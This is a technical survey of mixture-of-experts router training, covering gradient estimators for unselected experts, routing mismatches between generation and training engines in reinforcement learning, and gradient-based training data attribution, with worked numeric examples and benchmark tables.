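Picking the best of 32 sampled routes after seeing the answer favors the alternatives, so the 20.4-point gap does not measure how much a better router could gain. If the alternatives' probabilities were normally distributed around the standard route's, the highest of the 32 would be about two standard deviations above it. A standard deviation of ten points would then produce the whole gap, even if the standard route were as good as the average alternative.

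The low rank of the standard route may have a similar explanation. The standard route uses the highest scores without noise, and the alternatives scatter around it. A route near the center will seldom be either the best or the worst, so a rate below 3% does not mean that the router does worse than chance. On Qwen's fragile tokens, the standard route was in the top ten slightly more often than expected by chance. Its probability also stayed close to the average of the alternatives at all levels of difficulty. These figures suggest that the router has little useful information about fragile tokens, not that it systematically picks bad routes.

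The next token in a correct solution is an imperfect standard too. Suppose a solution could continue equally well with either of two words. One route gives the first word a probability of 70%, another gives the second word 70%, and the standard route gives each 50%. Whichever word the model wrote, the analysis would report a gap of 20 percentage points, but no router could have known in advance which word to favor. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the actual token was a matter of chance. The EPO result therefore matters despite its small size, because a router could not learn to exploit gaps that were due only to chance.

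Even if the routing failure is real, the blind spot may not be its cause. The formula proves that standard training does not compare executed routes with unexecuted ones on the same token, but not that this omission produced the pattern in the four models. Yoon and colleagues call the two consistent but leave it to future work to train a model with the missing comparison and see whether the pattern disappears. Part of the pattern would appear anyway, because a probability of 99.6% has far less room to rise than one of 40%. The blind spot also can't by itself explain why OLMoE's router ranks routes so much better on fragile tokens than DeepSeek-V2-Lite's, because both trained on the loss of the executed route.

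Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence in *Awakening Dormant Experts* that routers pass over useful experts. They removed experts one at a time on difficult tokens and measured how much the loss rose. They then gave a larger fixed bonus in the selection to experts whose removal raised the loss more. They also activated fewer experts in layers that seemed to handle syntax and more in layers that seemed to hold factual knowledge, keeping the total about the same. Accuracy rose by 3.1% on average across three factual benchmarks, with no retraining.

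This test avoids the main weakness of the best-of-32 comparison, because the model chooses its experts without access to the answer. The bonus resembles DeepSeek-V3's selection bias, except that it depends on an expert's effect on the loss instead of its load. However, Hu and colleagues measured each expert only on tokens the router had already sent to it, and inferred that it would also help on tokens where it had a low score. They attribute the problem to common patterns dominating the training data and to pressure to balance the load. This explanation differs from the blind spot but is compatible with it.

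*Self-Routing* (2026) tests how much a learned router contributes by removing it and using some of the numbers in the token's internal representation directly as expert scores. Language models trained this way stayed competitive with models that had a learned router, across several sizes and numbers of experts. Even randomly chosen positions in the representation worked, provided they stayed fixed during training. Routing in these models still depends on the token, and training can still shape it because the layers below can learn to adjust the scores. But if a separate router adds so little, much of an MoE model's quality must come from the other layers and the experts adapting to the routes that run.

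## Giving the router credit for experts that did not run

Ordinary training never compares the executed route with the routes the router rejected. Expert Preference Optimization makes this comparison, but it has to run dozens of alternatives, which takes a lot of compute. Methods that need less compute make the selection random and estimate the missing part of the gradient, fill in the outputs of experts that did not run, or redesign the layer so that its output no longer jumps when the route changes.

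### A gradient for the selection itself

When a layer selects its experts at random, its average loss has a true gradient with respect to the router's scores. Gong and colleagues write it as an average over random routes of two terms:

```
  (loss − baseline) × derivative of log(probability of the route)
+ derivative of the loss with the route held fixed
```

The second term is the usual one. The first is the policy gradient, which uses REINFORCE with the average loss on the other examples in the batch as the baseline.

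The earlier example had three experts with scores 2, 1 and 0.9 and outputs 1, 2 and 6, a target of 5 and k = 2. Top-k routing always ran experts 1 and 2, so expert 3 received no gradient. If the layer instead draws two experts one after the other, with probabilities given by the softmax of the scores, it runs experts 1 and 2 on 47% of draws, 1 and 3 on 42%, and 2 and 3 on 11%. For expert 3's score, the policy gradient averages −2.23 and the usual term averages −2.41, so both raise the score. Random selection therefore helps even without the policy gradient, because expert 3 now runs on more than half of the draws and the usual term is no longer zero.

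The policy gradient is noisy. If the rest of the batch is harder and the baseline is 20, drawing experts 1 and 2 gives a gradient of +3.6 for expert 3's score, and drawing experts 2 and 3 gives −12.7. The average is still −2.23, but a single draw can push the score in the wrong direction.

Gong and colleagues therefore multiply the policy gradient by a factor λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the gradient is unbiased, and at λ = 0 the policy gradient disappears. Their convergence bound after T training steps contains two terms that depend on λ:

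```
2λ²σ² / √T  +  3(1 − λ)²R²
```

Here σ² bounds the variance of the policy gradient, and R is the gradient's largest average size. The first term, due to variance, shrinks as training continues, but the second, due to bias, does not. The λ that minimizes the bound is therefore larger for longer training. If σ² is 1,000 times R², it is about 0.13 for 10,000 steps and 0.6 for a million.

In small language models with 128 experts, the best λ gave a perplexity about 7 points lower than λ = 1 and 2 to 3 points lower than λ = 0. The unbiased gradient (λ = 1) therefore did worse than leaving out the policy gradient (λ = 0). Engineers must still find λ by trial and error. The method adds little computation, since each update needs one forward pass with k experts. But even at λ = 1, it removes the mismatch only if the model keeps choosing experts at random. A deployed model that always takes the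 top k experts runs a different computation from the one the gradient credited.

### Estimating the missing term from one expert

SparseMixer, an earlier method, replaces the noisy policy gradient with a smoother approximation. Liu, Gao and Chen (2023) developed it in *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* for layers that run one randomly drawn expert and multiply its output by its gate weight. The straight-through estimator would compare the drawn expert's output with those of the other experts, which requires running all of them. SparseMixer compares that output with zero instead, so only the drawn expert has to run.

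The simplest version multiplies the slope of the loss at the layer's output by that output. Liu and colleagues' equations show that, on average, this equals the gradient that ordinary training already computes from the gate weight. The ordinary gradient in such a layer is therefore a rough estimate of the term it leaves out, which may be one reason ordinary training works.

SparseMixer improves the estimate with the midpoint method, which takes the slope at half the output. If the layer in the example draws expert 3 alone, with a gate weight of 0.196, it outputs 1.17. The loss is then 14.64, which is 10.36 lower than the loss of 25 at an output of zero. The slope at the full output gives an estimate of 8.99 for this drop, and the slope at half the output gives 10.36. The midpoint method is exact when the loss is quadratic in the layer's output, but a real network's loss is not.

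To obtain this slope from a single run, the layer must output half its usual value, which creates a new mismatch between training and use. SparseMixer limits this mismatch by halving the output only when the drawn expert is not the one with the highest score. Liu and colleagues found that halving the output every time trained worse in every setting and was unstable with two experts.

On English–German translation, SparseMixer raised the score of a two-expert model from 28.17 to 28.72 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. With 16 experts, the score rose from 27.81 to 28.08, below the 28.33 of an ordinary network without experts. The time per update did not change, and SparseMixer matched the baseline's training loss with 40% to 50% fewer updates. SparseMixer also added a learned scale to the layer's output, so the gradient estimate does not account for the whole gain. However,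 removing the midpoint method slowed training.

### An average in place of the missing output

Default MoE lets experts that did not run affect the router's update. The method, from *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Panda, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), keeps a running average of each expert's past outputs. For each token, the layer runs the top k experts and uses the stored average for every other expert. It then adds these outputs together, weighted by a softmax over all the router's scores.

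The layer uses the averages in both the forward and backward passes, so the gradient is the exact derivative of what the layer computed, as long as the selection of experts stays fixed. But the layer no longer computes what a top-k layer would, and the gradient credits an expert that did not run for its average output, which may differ from what the expert would have produced on this token.

If expert 3 in the example outputs 6 on every token, its stored average is also 6. The derivative for its score is −4.18, so training correctly raises the score. If expert 3 is instead specialized, and outputs 6 on some tokens and −6 on others so that its average is 0, the derivative becomes +1.59. Training then lowers the score, even though expert 3 is the right expert for this token. The more an expert's output depends on the token, the less informative its average is about any one token.

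Panda and colleagues argue that the error averages to zero because the stored value represents the expert's mean output, and differences from a mean cancel out. Their argument is too optimistic because the stored average comes only from tokens the router sent to that expert, while the error arises on tokens it sent elsewhere. The error is also multiplied by the loss gradient, which varies by token.

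This problem does not arise in a synthetic test by Gong and colleagues, in which the router had to pick 3 of up to 512 fixed vectors. A fixed vector equals its own average, so the stored values were accurate once a vector had been selected often enough. With 512 candidates, Default MoE had a squared error of 0.0033, compared with 0.0060 for ordinary top-k, 0.0043 for SparseMixer and 0.0029 for hybrid gradients, Gong and colleagues' own method. In their language models, where an expert's output depends on the token, Default MoE was worse than ordinary top-k in six of nine configurations.

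Panda and colleagues obtained better results in much larger models. They trained two models with 2 billion parameters, eight experts per layer and k = 1 on 320 billion tokens. The Default MoE model averaged 43.4 on ten benchmarks, against 42.2 for the top-k model, and reached a fixed perplexity with 9% fewer tokens. It processed about 2% fewer tokens per second, but the slowdown was only 0.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters.

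Better credit for the router may not be the only reason the averages help. When Panda and colleagues used the averages only in the backward pass, the model trained less well than when they used them in both passes, so part of the benefit came from changing the layer's output. The average's decay rate also needed careful tuning in models with 32 experts.

### Running every expert during training

A more direct solution is to compute the missing outputs. *DenseMixer* does this when fine-tuning existing MoE models, by running every expert on every token. The layer's output still uses only the top k experts, so the forward result is unchanged. The backward pass treats the selection as the identity function. After training, the model again runs only k experts per token.

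This removes the guesswork about what the other experts would have output, but replaces the missing derivative of the selection with a surrogate. The gradient depends on where the straight-through estimator is applied. A top-k layer multiplies each softmax probability by a mask, which is 1 for selected experts and 0 for the rest. Panda and colleagues describe a version, which they approximate with stored averages, that treats this whole product as the identity, so every expert's output counts fully in the gradient. DenseMixer applies the estimator only to the mask. By the product rule, a selected expert's output gets a weight of 1 plus its softmax probability, and an unselected expert's output gets a weight of only its softmax probability, which may be 0.01 or less in a layer with 64 experts.

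The difference matters in the three-expert example if the gate weights are softmax probabilities without rescaling. The table gives the derivative with respect to expert 3's score. Training raises the score when the derivative is negative.

| Backward pass | Expert 3 would output 6 | Expert 3 would output −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Straight-through on the mask only (DenseMixer) | 0.80 | 3.75 |
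| Straight-through on the whole product | −5.93 | 9.11 |

Ordinary training doesn't distinguish the two cases. DenseMixer does, but it still lowers the useful expert's score, though more slowly. The third version raises that score. Paulus and colleagues advise applying the estimator once, to a product, which would favor the third version here.

DenseMixer's signal still helped in practice. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it raised the average over nine mathematics, science and coding benchmarks by 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the sampling settings. On the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B, the average rose from 35.44 to 38.35. A control that ran every expert but kept the ordinary gradient scored 36.12, so most of this gain came from the changed gradient. Training the Qwen model took about 1.46 times as much computation, and runs took 9% to 33% longer across the models tested. The developers propose the method for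 fine-tuning, where the extra computation is easier to accept than in pretraining.

### Selection probabilities in the backward pass

ProbMoE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, combines random selection with a straight-through update. It treats selecting each expert as a separate coin flip, whose probability is the sigmoid of the expert's score, and keeps only the outcomes in which exactly k experts are selected. The forward pass draws one such set and runs it. The backward pass replaces the mask for that set with each expert's marginal, which is its overall probability of being in a drawn set. ProbMoE computes these marginals exactly and quickly, even though there may be trillions of possible sets.

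The marginals are exact, but using them in place of the mask still gives a surrogate gradient. It extrapolates from the drawn set of experts to other sets, as the straight-through estimator does for categories. The published gradient formula sums contributions from all the experts' outputs, but the published algorithm keeps only the weights of the experts that ran, so the outputs of the others can't affect the update.

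An expert that did not run still gets a gradient, because the marginals always add up to k. Raising expert 3's score lowers the marginals of the other two. If reducing the drawn experts' contribution would lower the loss, training will tend to raise expert 3's score, whether expert 3 would have output 6 or −6. But ProbMoE varies which experts it runs. In the example, expert 3 runs on about 55% of draws, and on those draws the update uses its output. After training, the model runs the most probable set of experts, which is the ordinary top k, so training and use differ here as well.

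Zhao and colleagues compared ProbMoE's gradient with DenseMixer's on a synthetic problem with 10 experts and k = 5, where they could compute the true gradient over all 252 sets. The average cosine distance from the true gradient was 0.097 for ProbMoE and 0.135 for DenseMixer, but these results varied between runs by 0.07 and 0.10 respectively, so ProbMoE's advantage is uncertain. ProbMoE trained almost as fast as the ordinary method and used about as much memory, while DenseMixer needed substantially more.

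The forward and backward passes also have to match. In a test on grade-school mathematics with three random seeds, ProbMoE answered 50.2% of problems correctly, while random selection combined with DenseMixer's gradient answered 46.6%.

### Removing the jump

A layer can also select experts without causing a jump in its output. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) replaces the softmax and top-k with a ReLU, which leaves positive scores unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. An expert runs if its score is positive, and the score is its gate weight, so the expert's contribution shrinks toward 0 before the expert stops running. If expert 3 outputs 6, lowering its score from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the layer's output by 0.06. In the earlier top-k example, switching experts near a tie moved the output from 1.33 to 4.

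ReMoE is the only method here that removes the mismatch without creating another. The layer's output is continuous, so ordinary backpropagation gives its correct derivative except at the ReLU's kink, and the same layer runs in training and in use. But the blind spot remains, because the ReLU is flat below 0 and an expert with a negative score gets no gradient from the token's loss, however useful the expert would be. That zero is the correct derivative for small changes in the score. The loss provides information about an expert only once its score has become positive, for example through updates from similar tokens.

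The number of active experts is no longer fixed either, and training needs another mechanism to keep it near a target. Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2025) object in *LD-MoLE* that some tokens may end up with no expert. Their router subtracts a threshold from the experts' scores, sets negative results to 0 and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It chooses the threshold so that at least one expert always runs, and a small network adjusts the number of active experts for each token. They use it for small add-on experts during fine-tuning, where it had a higher average score than both top-k and ReLU routing.

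Wang, Zhu and Chen report that ReMoE consistently outperformed top-k routing across model sizes and numbers of experts, and that its advantage grew as they added experts.

### Comparisons on equal terms

Most of the reported gains come from different models, datasets and training lengths, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Two studies each tested several methods on a single model. Gong and colleagues trained very small language models from scratch on 820 million tokens, with k = 3 and fewer than 4 million active parameters. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

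| Method | 8 experts, one layer | 128 experts, one layer | 64 experts, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 86.33 | 85.82 | 69.21 |
| SparseMixer | 87.87 | 86.05 | 69.95 |
| Default MoE | 87.52 | 84.94 | 67.76 |
| Random selection, λ = 0 | 84.80 | 74.39 | 59.67 |
| Hybrid gradients, best λ | 84.12 | 71.84 | 58.65 |

Hybrid gradients did best in every column, but most of the improvement came from random selection, which tries other experts. With 128 experts, random selection alone lowered perplexity by 11.4 points. Adding the policy gradient, which estimates the missing term, lowered it by another 2.6.

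Default MoE clearly beat SparseMixer in a comparison by Panda and colleagues, but the comparison covered only 10 billion tokens, which is probably too few to judge SparseMixer. They note that in earlier work by SparseMixer's developers, the method trailed ordinary training for the first 500 billion tokens.

Zhao and colleagues compared methods for fine-tuning Qwen1.5-MoE, a model with 14 billion parameters. They took the results for Default MoE, SparseMixer and ReMoE from the DenseMixer project. Higher scores are better.

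| Method | Mathematics | Coding | Law | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen router | 53.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 38.3 |
| Ordinary top-k | 53.3 | 32.8 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 39.0 |
| SparseMixer | 1.3 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Default MoE | 51.0 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 24.0 | 38.4 |
| ReMoE | 46.3 | 33.0 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| DenseMixer | 55.0 | 34.0 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 41.0 |
| ProbMoE | 53.3 | 35.0 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 44.4 |

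The three methods with the lowest scores all change what the layer outputs, whereas DenseMixer leaves the output unchanged and ProbMoE changes only which experts run. The Qwen model had learned to work with ordinary top-k outputs, so the three methods disrupted it before they could improve its router. They are poor choices for a short fine-tuning run on a finished model, but their scores don't show that they would fail in pretraining.

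ProbMoE's largest leads are in law, translation and summaries, where each test had only 100 examples and a language model graded the answers. In some cases it also trained for more passes over the data. On the 1,319 mathematics problems, DenseMixer's lead of 1.7 points over ordinary training is within sampling error. A router kept fixed during fine-tuning did at least as well as one trained the ordinary way in four of the five columns. Fine-tuning is thus a weak test of how well a method trains a router, since the experts can adapt to the routes the router already chooses.

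### Use in large models

Some large models use altered router gradients. *GRIN* (2024) describes a Microsoft model with 42 billion parameters, 6.6 billion of them active per token. Its developers trained it with a more accurate successor to SparseMixer. They chose this method after promising results in controlled comparisons with conventional training. According to Panda and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE also uses SparseMixer.

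The largest example is *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a scientific model with about a trillion parameters. Its forward pass uses ordinary top-k routing with rescaled gate weights. Its backward pass differentiates a softmax over all the experts' scores, so every score gets a gradient on every token. But the layer runs only the selected experts, so the gradient contains no information about what the others would have output.

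The other methods have less evidence at scale. The largest models in the papers on Default MoE, ProbMoE and DenseMixer have 7, 14 and 30 billion parameters, and only the Default MoE experiments involved pretraining.

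## Reinforcement learning when generation and training choose different experts

In reinforcement learning for language models, a generation engine built for speed, such as SGLang, generates several answers to each prompt. A checker scores them. A training engine such as Megatron then processes the answers, recomputes the probability of every token and calculates the gradient. GRPO, a widely used method, gives every token in an answer an advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the average for its prompt and negative if it scored below. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

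Even with the same weights, the two engines don't compute exactly the same numbers. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, and the engines add in different orders, use different GPU routines and process different numbers of requests together. In an ordinary network these discrepancies usually stay small, but in an MoE model they can change which expert is chosen when two have nearly equal scores.

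### One token, two routes

RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement learning system, gives the example of a token routed to experts {2, 7} in generation and {2, 8} in training. Suppose expert 2 has a score of 2 in both engines. The generation engine computes 1.001 for expert 7 and 1.000 for expert 8, and the training engine computes the reverse. In both engines, the gate weights are about 0.73 for expert 2 and 0.27 for the other chosen expert. Suppose also that the layer's output is the log-odds of the token the model wrote, and that experts 2, 7 and 8 would output 1, 3 and −3.

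During generation, the layer outputs 1.54 and the token has a probability of 82%. During training, it outputs −0.08 and the same token has a probability of 48%.

If the answer was correct, training raises the token's probability along the training engine's route. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to expert 8's score is −0.41, so training lowers that score, and it also changes expert 8's parameters. Expert 7, which made the token likely during generation, gets no gradient. The derivative along the route used during generation would have been 0.07 for expert 7's score and zero for expert 8's.

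### The probability ratio

GRPO takes its objective from PPO, an older method that often makes several updates on one batch of answers. PPO weights each token by a ratio w, which is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights before the first update. With advantage A and a margin ε of about 0.2, training maximizes

```
min( w × A,  clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )
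```

The training engine computes both probabilities in w. But the generation engine drew the token, so a full correction would divide by the generation engine's probability instead. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR2*, write this full ratio as a product:

```
current / generation  =  (old / generation)  ×  (current / old)
```

The first factor measures the gap between the engines, and the second is w. Before any update, w in the example is 0.48/0.48 = 1, while the full ratio is 0.48/0.82 = 0.58. Training therefore gives the token full weight, even though the model would have generated it much less often on the training engine. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) corrects for this by multiplying the token's loss by the first factor, usually capped at 2.

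Routing changes can also make w extreme. Suppose a token has a probability of 30% in generation under experts {2, 7} and 1% in training under {2, 8}, and the answer is wrong. If a small update tips the training router back to {2, 7}, the token's probability returns to 30% and w becomes 30. The clip doesn't help, because with a negative advantage the minimum selects the unclipped term. (With a positive advantage, the clip would have removed the token's gradient.) The token's gradient is therefore weighted 30 times as heavily as that of an ordinary token with the same advantage, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. The damaged model then generates the next batch of answers, so the drift compounds, as RadixArk notes.

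### How often the routes differ

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often generation and training chose different experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, about 20 million tokens, and passed the same text through Megatron. The router selected a different set of experts in about 10% of its decisions, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

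The second figure mostly follows from the first. The model has 48 MoE layers, and if each decision differed independently with a probability of 10%, more than 99% of tokens would be affected in at least one layer. Most of these differences matter little, since the experts that swap places are near the cutoff and have the smallest gate weights. The two engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2 for only about 1 token in 4,000. That is still two or three tokens in a 10,000-token answer, and roughly ten times the rate in Qwen3-8B, a comparable model without experts.

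### Replaying the recorded route

Ma and colleagues' remedy is **rollout routing replay** (R3), where "rollout" means generating answers. The generation engine records which experts it selected for every token and layer. The training engine runs those experts instead of selecting its own, but computes their gate weights from its own current scores, so the router still learns. In the example, training now runs experts 2 and 7, the token's probability returns to 82%, and expert 7 gets the gradient.

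On Qwen3-30B-A3B, replay cut the average divergence between the engines' probabilities from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 for the model without experts. Differences in routing therefore accounted for most of the extra divergence in the MoE model. Ma and colleagues then trained models for up to 180 steps, with one update per batch. The table shows each run's best average score on four mathematics benchmarks and the step at which training collapsed.

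| Starting model | Method | Best average score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | GRPO + TIS | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | GRPO + replay | 71.8 | None |
| Fine-tuned | GRPO + TIS + replay | 70.1 | None |
| Base | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Base | GRPO + TIS | 69.2 | None |
| Base | GRPO + replay | 70.7 | None |
| Base | GRPO + TIS + replay | 69.2 | None |

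With one update per batch, w is always 1, so extreme values of w can't explain these collapses. The mismatch was entirely in the factor that w leaves out. By step 60 of the first run, the two engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2 on over 10% of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%.

Replay also prevented collapse in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and in a software engineering task, where the score rose from 31.8% to 38.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. There is strong evidence that replay stabilizes training, but weaker evidence that it beats TIS when both are stable, because the best checkpoints of two runs on the base model differ by 1.5 points.

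These experiments also can't show how much of the harm came from crediting the wrong experts, because replay both changes which experts receive the gradient and brings the probabilities closer together. The failure of TIS on the fine-tuned model suggests that wrong credit may matter, since TIS reweights tokens without sending the gradient back to the experts that generated them. But its cap also leaves part of the probability gap uncorrected, which may have contributed to the failure.

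With the router's parameters frozen, training still collapsed at about step 120. Ma and colleagues conclude that the whole model deteriorates, not just the router. A frozen router can still change which experts it selects, because the layers below it keep changing its input.

### Replaying the trainer's own routes

An earlier form of replay records routes in the training engine. Reinforcement learning with several updates per batch has three forward passes: generation, a pass that recomputes the old probabilities, and the pass for each update. The earlier method records the experts selected in the second pass and reuses them in the third. Suppose the example token would select {2, 9} after the first update:

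| Method | Generation | Old probabilities | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | {2, 7} | {2, 8} | {2, 9} |
| Replay of the trainer's routes | {2, 7} | {2, 8} | {2, 8} |
| Rollout routing replay | {2, 7} | {2, 7} | {2, 7} |

Replaying the trainer's routes keeps w from jumping when the router changes, but it doesn't change the gap between the generation and training engines. With a single update per batch, it has no effect.

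### Routes that go stale

A recorded route lists the experts the model used when it generated the answer. After several updates, the current model may select other experts, but replay still trains the recorded ones. Dong and colleagues call this router staleness and bound the resulting gradient error by a constant times the distance between the recorded and current routes. For ordinary top-k routing, that distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound guarantees zero error only when the routes are identical.

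Predictive Routing Replay (PR2) is meant to record the route that the model will soon select. In the recording pass, a small linear predictor adds a correction to each expert's score before the top-k selection. Training replays the selected experts with the predictor turned off. An extra loss trains the predictor to match the router's scores after the first update, and a stop-gradient keeps that loss from changing the router.

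On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with two updates per batch, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 34.7 for GRPO, 37.6 with replay of the trainer's routes, and 46.8 with PR2. With eight updates, the scores were 30.3, 33.7 and 41.9. PR2 scored 1 to 3 points higher than replay on Moonlight-16B-A3B and less than 1 point higher on OLMoE-1B-7B.

Staleness may not explain the large gain on Qwen. At the end of the runs with two updates per batch, the recorded and current routes matched exactly in 88.8% of cases with ordinary replay and 91.5% with PR2. Route agreement was less than 3 points higher with PR2, but accuracy was 9 points higher. The predictor also changes which experts run while the model is exploring. The main comparison is with replay of the trainer's routes, so it doesn't show that PR2 beats rollout routing replay. Dong and colleagues describe a separate variant, PR3, that adds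 the predictor to the generation engine's routes.

*Router Drift Control* makes a related objection. If the current router selects expert 8 but the record contains expert 7, replay removes the gradient that expert 8 would have received. This biases the gradient relative to the model that training is now optimizing. Whether this is a fault depends on why the routes differ. If only the engines differ, the recorded route better predicts how the finished model will run, because a generation engine will also serve that model. If the weights have changed since the recording, the current route may be closer to what the model will run next.

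The alternative in that paper discards answers instead of changing their routes. For each answer, it compares how often each expert ran in the two engines, averages the difference over layers, and drops the 8% of answers with the largest difference. Because the score counts total use, two opposite swaps within one answer cancel out. In training on answers from older weights, this filter combined with TIS averaged 65.4 on two years of AIME problems, compared with 60.9 for replay and 59.9 for TIS alone. Replay kept the reward from collapsing but lost accuracy late in training. The comparison with replay is uneven because the filter was combined with TIS and replay was not.

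TIS alone also beat replay alone on AIME 2025 in all three of the paper's synchronous settings, unlike in Ma and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that generation used 8-bit numbers and training used 16-bit ones, which adds errors that replay can't remove.

Some answers have no single route to replay, because engines often pause a long answer, load new weights and continue. Before continuing, the engine reprocesses the text already written and may select different experts for it. The engine generated the early tokens with the old routes, but the later tokens depend on intermediate values it recomputed with the new ones. Ma and colleagues show that no single recording for the early part is consistent with both. Training can process the two parts as separate sequences, which takes extra computation. Alternatively, the engine can reuse the old routes when it reprocesses the text,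 or keep the old intermediate values, though keeping them may make the continuation worse.

### Evidence from other training systems

Engineers disagree about whether replay is worth using in asynchronous training, where generation continues while the weights change. RadixArk offers it as an option but warns that it "might" have limited effect there, because so many other things differ between generation and training. The company left it off when training GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, and used TIS instead. After 100 steps, the divergence between the engines was near its starting value, so training can stay stable for at least that long without replay. But RadixArk reports no matching run with replay, so we can't tell from this run whether replay would have had much effect.

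*Stale but Stable* (2026) found that replay improved GRPO when the answers were one version old. But GRPO with replay performed worse than replay combined with GSPO, which uses one probability ratio for a whole answer, both at that age and with older answers. The paper notes that replay fixes only the choice of experts. The layer's inputs, the router scores and the experts' weights can still differ.

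The overhead of replay seems to depend on how it is engineered. A record of the experts chosen for 32,000 tokens, at eight per layer across 60 layers, takes about 60 megabytes. Ma and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3.45%. In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) report an overhead of 1.9% in their system, compared with 32% in the widely used veRL under the same configuration. The lower overhead makes replay more practical, but it is not evidence about stability.

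The number of experts per token should matter too. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that they trained with asynchronous reinforcement learning. It runs only one of 16 experts per layer, so a changed selection replaces the layer's whole output rather than a small share of it. But their router gives more decisive scores than a standard linear one, which should make near-ties rarer. They write that stable training took substantial work on numerical precision.

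A stricter remedy is to make both engines compute identical numbers. RadixArk does this with matching GPU routines whose results don't depend on the batch, which brings the measured difference in token probabilities to exactly zero. So far this works only for two small models without experts, and generation is slower. It also can't help when the answers come from older weights. The engines can also differ in discrete choices other than experts. *Macaron-V1* (2026) notes that models with sparse attention, which read only a subset of earlier tokens, can select different tokens in the two engines.

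### Experts outside the record

*T1* (2026) says that with replay, the experts that receive the gradient are "exactly those that produced the sample". Experts that did not run still get no signal from the token, for the same reason as in ordinary top-k training, so replay can credit a new expert only if that expert first runs during generation.

*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two steps by having the model try other experts during generation, then replaying those routes in training. If the model used experts {2, 9} for the example token and the answer was correct, replay would send the gradient to expert 9. Without replay, the training engine would return to {2, 8}, and expert 8 would receive the gradient for an answer that expert 9 helped produce.

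## Tracing a learned behavior back to training updates

When a finished model behaves in an unexpected way, researchers want to know which training data caused it. The clearest definition is the counterfactual one, in which data caused a behavior if the behavior would have been different without it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) makes this precise by giving every training example a weight, with 1 for ordinary use and 0 for removal, and treating the trained model's output as a function of those weights. The architecture, optimizer and learning rate schedule stay fixed. A straight-through estimator (STE) or a top-k router is part of that fixed procedure, so the output under other weights is still defined even when the updates were not true gradients.

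Measuring directly how the training data shaped a behavior requires retraining the model for each change in the data. Two methods that use less compute estimate the answer from gradients, so the mismatch introduces errors into their estimates.

### TracIn and influence functions

**TracIn** follows the training run step by step. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an idealized run that uses one example per step. For a test example that shows the behavior, each training example's score is the total fall in the test loss over the steps that used it. The scores of all training examples therefore add up exactly to the fall in the test loss during training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares this to Integrated Gradients, which also splits a total change into contributions along a path.

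Measuring the test loss at every step requires choosing the test example in advance or replaying the run. Garima and colleagues therefore approximate each fall with a product of two gradients:

```
fall in test loss ≈ learning rate × (test gradient) · (training gradient)
```

The product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the test example. In a small digit classifier, the approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the practical version can be less accurate because it computes the products only at saved checkpoints.

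**Influence functions** start from the finished model instead. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics. If the weights minimize the average loss over n examples, giving one example slightly more weight moves the minimum slightly. How far it moves depends on the example's gradient and on the curvature of the loss, given by a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, H. Removing an example should then change the test loss by about

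```
(1/n) × (test gradient) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the removed example)
```

The derivation assumes that the weights are at the minimum and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, or bowl-shaped. The losses of real networks are not convex, but the method still works to some degree. In a small network that had not converged, Koh and Liang's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the actual effects of removing examples and training further. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) later derived influence functions without assuming convexity, as a limit of differentiating through the training steps.

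### What rounding and routing break

Rounding violates the smoothness assumption. Between rounding boundaries, changing a shadow weight does not change the loss, so the loss's slope and curvature are both 0 and H has no inverse. Koh and Liang add a small constant to the curvature when a network has not converged. Doing so here would make the formula computable, but every score would be 0, and so would TracIn's gradient products.

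*Concept Influence* (2026), an attribution method, requires the behavior it traces to be a differentiable function of the weights. Researchers could meet this requirement by differentiating with respect to the deployed weights, as the STE does, but those weights are usually not at a minimum of the loss. For example, the earlier loss (q − 0.4)² has a nonzero slope at every grid point.

Koh and Liang found a way around a milder problem. They trained a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which has a kink, and influence functions greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they replaced the hinge with a close smooth approximation for the influence calculation only, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.95 with those measured by retraining. They suggest doing the same with other non-differentiable components. A smooth staircase could replace rounding, but their result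 is weak evidence that this would work, because rounding makes the loss itself jump, while a kink changes only its slope.

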